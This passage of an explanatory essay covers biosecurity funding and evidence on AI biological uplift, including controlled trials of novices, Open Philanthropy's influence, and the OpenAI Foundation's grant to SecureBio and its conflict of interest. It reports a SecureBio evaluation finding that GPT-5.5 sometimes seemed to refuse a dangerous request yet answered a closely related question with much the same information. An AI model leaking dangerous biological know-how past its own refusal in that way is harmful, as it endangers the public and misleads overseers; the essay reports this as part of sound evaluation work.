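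Only one of the cited works was an experiment on the question. Students without graduate training in science used several chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The experiment had no control group of students with only a search engine, so it couldn't show whether the chatbots made any difference. A second study, which came out while the writer was working on the essay, also had no control group. Its participants, who knew some biology, used two versions of an open model, one of which had its safeguards removed and was given extra training on virology.

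The writer then looked at who had paid for the research and found that Open Philanthropy had funded the authors or their employers in almost every case. Two of the first experiment's authors worked at SecureBio, which received $1,420,937 over three years from Open Philanthropy. The review article's author had received a $77,000 grant, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy organization that cited the researchers, had received at least $5 million. The writer suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to know the truth and failed to notice the missing control groups, or might have wanted research that would support a policy it already favored.

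One of the second study's authors accepted much of the criticism. The author agreed that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered and rejected one. The author also agreed that the paper did not show that open models available then made bioterrorism by non-experts significantly more likely, but argued that it was mainly about future models. Those could work like a cheap expert tutor, the author said, answering questions a beginner would normally ask a senior colleague.

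This is a reasonable argument about the future, but the experiment did little to support it. Its author said it was partly meant to make the danger clearer to policymakers, which is close to what the essay complained about. Others who replied thought the essay was unfair to the policy papers. The paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI included a footnote saying that it was not claiming existing models were too risky. The second study had proposed making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance, not a ban. The essay's writer admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought that an insurance requirement would in practice stop almost anyone from releasing an open model.

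A SecureBio employee argued that some of the strongest evidence was too dangerous to publish. The essay's writer replied that people who use secret evidence to call for new laws have to be especially careful with the evidence they do publish.

### What controlled studies have found

Researchers have since run the kind of comparison that was missing in 2023. A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had people with no laboratory experience carry out a complex procedure. Some could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the others had only the internet. The study was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

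*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, using materials that couldn't cause an outbreak.

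Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 69 percent compared with 55 percent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task before failing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

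This doesn't show that the models were useless. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

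AI made a much bigger difference on questions that people can answer at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, compared novices with and without access to models. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and over 17 percent with them. On a test of practical virology problems, the average scores were 5 percent and 28 percent. SecureBio had created that test, and OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on it in 2025, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*.

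The two 2026 results are fairly consistent. Models can give a beginner much better answers, but a beginner may not notice when an answer is wrong, and answers alone don't teach someone to keep cells alive. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. These limits may not last, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and the companies have since released much stronger ones. Transformer reported that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were still more worried about people with training than about novices.

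The essay was right that the early evidence was poor. The later studies do not make the 2023 experiments better, but they do support part of what the authors expected, since models have become very good at answering practical questions about biology. It is still uncertain whether the models make an attack much more likely.

### Did the funder cause the weak evidence?

The essay's case against Open Philanthropy itself was weaker. It showed that most of the researchers had the same funder, but not that the funder had asked for a particular conclusion or approved the design of the experiments. The $1.4 million was for SecureBio's research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology in general. The Future Fund also gave SecureBio $1.2 million in 2022, and the OpenAI Foundation has supported it since. One person who had spent a year and a half at another organization funded by Open Philanthropy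 could recall only one project that had come from the funder.

Open Philanthropy had also paid for work that reached the opposite conclusion. One paper argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk, because an attacker's main obstacles were logistics and the need for real-world data. A commenter pointed out that the essay had missed this paper, though it did mention a similar one by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. These papers are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy paid only for conclusions it wanted.

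They don't fully answer the criticism, though. The essay's writer had found no discussion of the Future of Humanity Institute paper on the main EA forums, while policy papers kept citing the experiment with no control group. If that is typical, alarming findings will get most of the attention even if Open Philanthropy funds researchers who disagree with each other. Open Philanthropy also tends to support people who already take these risks seriously, and they may not look very hard for evidence against their own view, even if nobody tells them what to find. A funder of its size could also have insisted on a control group.

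Open Philanthropy continued to fund SecureBio after the criticism. *SecureBio — General Support* records another $4 million in November 2024. SecureBio's researchers have since worked on studies with proper comparisons, and other funders have paid for some of the research. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the grantmaker Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, funded the 2025 laboratory trial.

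Those funders have interests of their own. AI companies would benefit from a finding that their models are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues said the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The trial still depended on people Open Philanthropy had supported. SecureBio staff helped with it, and one sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count as completing the study.

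## From 2025: money from AI companies and other new funders

Attracting more donors was one of the main reasons Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied just over $100 million in 2024 and about twice that in 2025. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving invited anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Donors could put money into its funds or choose from a list of possible grants. It offered these lists to donors who wanted to make their own decisions, and in areas where it thought a wider mix of funders was especially important.

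It did not say whether biosecurity was one of those areas. A donor who chose from a list would add a second fortune to the field's funding and could turn down a project Coefficient Giving liked. But Coefficient Giving's staff would still decide which projects were on the list.

Coefficient Giving also funds some of the newer sources of support for biosecurity work. It has paid Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that develops respirators and ways to disinfect air, to make grants to others. It also supports a program at Renaissance Philanthropy that helps people develop proposals for large biosecurity projects. An organization with help from all three would seem to have varied funders while depending largely on one fortune.

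### Faster spending and AI wealth

Coefficient Giving said its biosecurity team opened its 2026 call for proposals to "spend more and spend faster". The team expected to grant more than $100 million during the year and had passed that amount by early September. The first application was limited to 500 words, and people working alone or in companies could apply. This is more open than Sloan's practice of inviting proposals from a small number of people, although one team still sets the priorities and chooses which proposals to fund.

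In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger praised Snyder-Beattie, the head of its biosecurity program, for taking on the whole problem of worst-case pandemics, but warned that a funder with its own strategy can start treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Berger was writing about the whole organization, but his warning is close to Lentzos's complaint in 2019.

Coefficient Giving also invests in companies, since some of the AI safety and biosecurity work it values most happens there. In October 2026 it promised to give any shares it receives from these investments directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The foundation distributes mosquito nets, and Coefficient Giving has supported it for 15 years. The promise is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's work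 on AI policy independent, because by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a stake in the companies it funds. Nobody knows yet what the shares will be worth.

This removes one conflict of interest but doesn't affect shares that donors hold for other reasons, and many future donors are likely to own part of an AI company. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported Berger's estimate that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to US philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The estimate relies on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation does.

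Berger said he had "basically no idea" what this would mean for Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices. Smith described the organization as a favorite of Anthropic executives, though Berger denied that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". It is also unclear how much would go to biosecurity. If 1 percent went to GCBR work, the field would receive $400 million a year, more than nine times what the four GCBR funders in the 2024 estimate gave together.

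Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that if this money pays for independent scrutiny of AI, that scrutiny will depend on AI companies' valuations. Relying on thousands of separate donors would be safer than relying on a single large donor like Sam Bankman-Fried, but a fall in AI share prices would hurt them all at once.

As with the FTX Future Fund, a new source of money doesn't necessarily make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving's judgment. That also depends on whether different people decide what to fund and whether they fund research on different questions.

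### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

In August 2026 SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to its detection division. The division looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs using metagenomic sequencing, which reads the DNA and RNA in a sample without targeting specific pathogens. Tests for known pathogens could miss an engineered one.

SecureBio's system took fourteen days to get from a sample to a usable result, and the grant is meant to cut that to three within a year. If an outbreak doubled every four days, a warning eleven days sooner would come when the outbreak was about a seventh as large. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from quicker transport, automated sample preparation and more efficient computing. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but had been running well below that because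 sequencing supplies are expensive. The grant will also extend the nasal swab program to three more cities and pay for attempts to find gaps that an attacker could exploit.

Coefficient Giving had helped build this system with earlier grants, including $3.4 million for the sequencing project. The new grant is five times that amount. It equals 57 percent of the 2024 estimate of Open Philanthropy's total annual biosecurity funding, $30 million, but no more than about a ninth of what Coefficient Giving granted in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

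In its call that spring, Coefficient Giving had put this kind of detection outside its core priorities. The OpenAI Foundation was therefore expanding a project that Coefficient Giving had supported early but no longer prioritized, which is what people hope a second large funder will do. The effect may have been modest, though. Jeff Kaufman, who leads the detection division, thought the work would have been delayed by about six months without money connected to OpenAI.

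### The conflict of interest

SecureBio's other division tests whether AI models, including OpenAI's, could help someone make a biological weapon. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. Kaufman discussed this conflict of interest publicly when SecureBio announced the grant. He asked whether the AI division might be lenient with OpenAI so that the detection division could get more of the foundation's money later.

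The grant grew out of a May 2025 conversation between Kaufman and Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman shared his notes with colleagues, they mainly responded that OpenAI could start by not making such models. Shavit later moved from the company to the foundation, as did Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder whom Shavit had introduced to Kaufman.

SecureBio keeps the grant in a separate account and can spend it only on detection. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and nobody in the detection division reviews the AI division's evaluations before publication. The grant places no limits on what SecureBio can publish. Kaufman says the foundation also wanted this separation and asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough.

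Kaufman's best evidence that these protections work is the AI division's April 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By then the two sides had been discussing the grant for months, and the division's leaders knew that the foundation had been encouraging but had not decided. They still published an evaluation that raised several concerns. The biggest was that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then answered a closely related question in a way that gave the user much the same information.

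This shows that a possible $17 million did not stop SecureBio from publishing embarrassing findings about OpenAI. But it is one case, described by the person whose division got the money, and we can't tell from it whether the evaluation would have been harsher without the grant. The separate account also gives less protection than it might seem to, because a grant for detection could free SecureBio's general funds for other work, and SecureBio as a whole would be worse off if the foundation stopped giving.

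Kaufman thought the payments for evaluations tied SecureBio more closely to AI companies than the grant did. AI companies usually pay SecureBio to evaluate their models, and OpenAI had paid for the GPT-5.5 evaluation. SecureBio also receives donations from Anthropic employees while evaluating Anthropic's models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists another SecureBio project, on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The new grant therefore added to SecureBio's existing dependence on AI companies.

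Kaufman worried most that SecureBio might gradually become more lenient without anyone asking it to. He promised to speak out if anyone used the detection money to put pressure on the evaluators, and to resign if necessary. That would help against open pressure but not against a slow change in attitude, which the people involved might not notice. He asked readers to point out anything SecureBio published about OpenAI or Anthropic that was unfairly positive, or unfairly negative to compensate.

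### Objections to the grant

One reader told Kaufman that admitting to the conflict did not fix it. The reader thought evaluators should not depend on payments from the companies they evaluate, and that a multi-year grant would have been a better sign of independence. Kaufman replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding, which might have been a mistake. SecureBio will need new money just as it finishes this project, and the foundation is an obvious source, so a longer grant would have helped.

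Kaufman was more worried about access than about payments. AI companies decide who can test their models before release. They often allow only a short time for testing, or provide a version with its safeguards on, so evaluators cannot measure what the model could do without them. An evaluator that criticizes a company may get less access next time, even if it has many other funders. Kaufman wanted governments to require companies to give evaluators access.

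The same reader feared that OpenAI would treat the grant as permission to keep making its models better at biology. Kaufman had considered that companies might feel safer with better early warning and spend less on their own safeguards, or might point to the grant when critics asked what they were doing. This use of the grant as political cover concerned him most. But he thought the effect would be small, because faster detection would prevent only part of the harm from an attack, and legal, moral and reputational pressure on companies mattered much more.

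The reader doubted that such pressure would restrain OpenAI, and Kaufman partly agreed. He called the company reckless and thought commercial competition was winning, but he argued that refusing the grant would not slow OpenAI down either. He is probably right about a single grant of this size. The argument gets weaker as more groups accept such grants. Each can say that its own refusal would change nothing, but together they leave few experts who don't take money from the industry.

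The reader also asked what other funders SecureBio could have turned to. Kaufman said that SecureBio would have found it extremely hard to raise enough if it had refused all money connected to AI companies. He said it would probably have had to cut the work drastically or do something less valuable that other funders preferred. He mainly meant money from Anthropic's employees, but said that Coefficient Giving should probably count as well. If it does, the two largest supporters of SecureBio's detection work both have ties to the AI industry, though to different companies.

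### The rest of OpenAI's money

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba described the foundation's larger program for protecting society from the risks of AI. The foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in first grants across four areas: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba did not say how the foundation would divide the money, but an equal split would give biology about $33 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave in 2024. The foundation expects to give more than $1 billion across all its programs within a year, and $25 billion to AI resilience and life sciences in the years ahead.

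This fortune is separate from Moskovitz and Tuna's, but it comes from a company whose products add to biological risk. The foundation's people and priorities also partly overlap with Coefficient Giving's. Berger said the foundation had hired Jacob Trefethen away from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. Trefethen doesn't run the biosecurity grants, but Zaremba thanked him for helping with the essay. Zaremba wants to fund protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, as Coefficient Giving does, though he gives more weight to early detection and medical countermeasures. A group that wants to limit what OpenAI can build would be unwise to rely on money from either the foundation or the company.

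The company makes its own grants. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that in August 2026 the company chose the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and 13 other organizations to share $1 million. An equal share would be about $71,000, compared with the $6 million NTI received from Open Philanthropy in 2017. NTI will study what prevents AI developers and biosecurity experts from sharing information about risks across borders and between laboratories. Each organization can also receive up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, but Chalfant gives that as the total for all 14. The credits could be worth far more than the cash, but an organization can't pay salaries with them.

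OpenAI also invests in biosecurity startups. It led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, which develops defenses against biological weapons made with AI, a month after backing the software company Valthos, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). These investments may produce useful technology, but OpenAI can profit from them, and they are little help to a nonprofit looking for a second donor.

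### Funders with other roots

Some of the other new money comes from older foundations and from government. The amounts are hard to compare because they include cash, investments and free use of AI models.

| Source | Recipient | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio's detection division | $17.2 million | Grant |
| OpenAI (the company) and other investors | Red Queen Bio | $15 million | Investment |
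| Hewlett Foundation | University of Virginia | $3.4 million | Grant |
| Unnamed donor advised by Sentinel Bio | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $1.1 million | Grant |
| UK government | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI (the company) | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Computing, model credits and access |
| Anthropic | AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |

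*Selected biosecurity funding from newer sources, 2025–2026. The date of the Johns Hopkins grant is uncertain.*

The Hewlett Foundation comes closest to being independent in all three ways. Its money comes from Hewlett-Packard, an older computer company, and it has no obvious connection to Coefficient Giving's staff. Its grant also pays for research that could embarrass other funders. Stephen Turner, who leads the project, said in the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) that companies, governments and funders base decisions about AI and biology largely on benchmark scores. His team will test how well those scores predict what people can do with a model.

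The researchers plan to recruit about 150 biology students and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory instructions with either an advanced AI model or a web search. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will then try to follow the instructions in a real laboratory without knowing which group wrote them. The 2023 experiments lacked this comparison with a search engine. A finding that high scores predict little would weaken the case for some of the evaluations Coefficient Giving wants to fund. Coefficient Giving has already asked for more studies comparing people with and without AI, but another funder now has a say in how researchers study the subject.

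Carnegie's return to biosecurity, which it had left by 2013, changes the subject of funding more clearly. It now supports a fellowship on reducing biological threats in Africa, according to the Brown Pandemic Center's *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (2026). Seven fellows will spend a year at six organizations, including Africa's public health agency and the United Nations office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. One manages high-containment laboratories in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and another helps regulate laboratory safety in Uganda.

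These are closer to the subjects Lentzos wanted the field to study, and unlike Open Philanthropy's scholarship holders, the fellows don't have to make GCBRs their chief interest. Carnegie's wealth is much older than the technology industry's, and Brown's staff run the program. But seven people a year can't do much to change who works in biosecurity worldwide.

Sentinel Bio is harder to judge because it is unclear whose money it gives away. The Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi* describes it as a philanthropic fund focused on the risks of combining biology with new technology. The best evidence about its finances is Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, which summarizes Sentinel's own description of its $1.1 million grant to the Johns Hopkins center. The summary doesn't name the donor, but it says Sentinel "advised an external donor" to make the grant, so Sentinel at least sometimes directs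 someone else's money. Its donors don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they overlap with Coefficient Giving's.

Qureshi, Sentinel's chief executive, has a different background from most people in EA, having worked on vaccine partnerships at the drug company Novavax and on community health at the United Nations. Sentinel's partners are more familiar. The Johns Hopkins center was already one of Open Philanthropy's main grantees, and NTI lists itself, CEPI and Sentinel as founding signatories of an agreement to consider biosecurity when funding biological research. Sentinel may give these organizations some extra financial security, but it hasn't clearly brought in new ones.

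The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab has the most money from outside philanthropy. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its total backing at up to £300 million, but only the government's £100 million is clearly cash. OpenAI will provide its share through Rosalind Biodefense, which *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as a program to help trusted developers build defenses against disease. Any part given as credits probably costs the AI companies less than its stated value, and researchers can spend it only on those companies' models.

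The lab will operate as an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, and its base funding will come from taxpayers, so it won't depend on Moskovitz and Tuna or on AI share prices. It will start with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, which were lower priorities in Coefficient Giving's 2026 call. It will still need OpenAI and Anthropic to keep giving it access to their best models, which could make it reluctant to criticize them. The government also wants philanthropists to contribute, so Coefficient Giving or the OpenAI Foundation could become donors. The lab's job is to develop technology with its partners, so a policy institute that needs general support would still have to look elsewhere.
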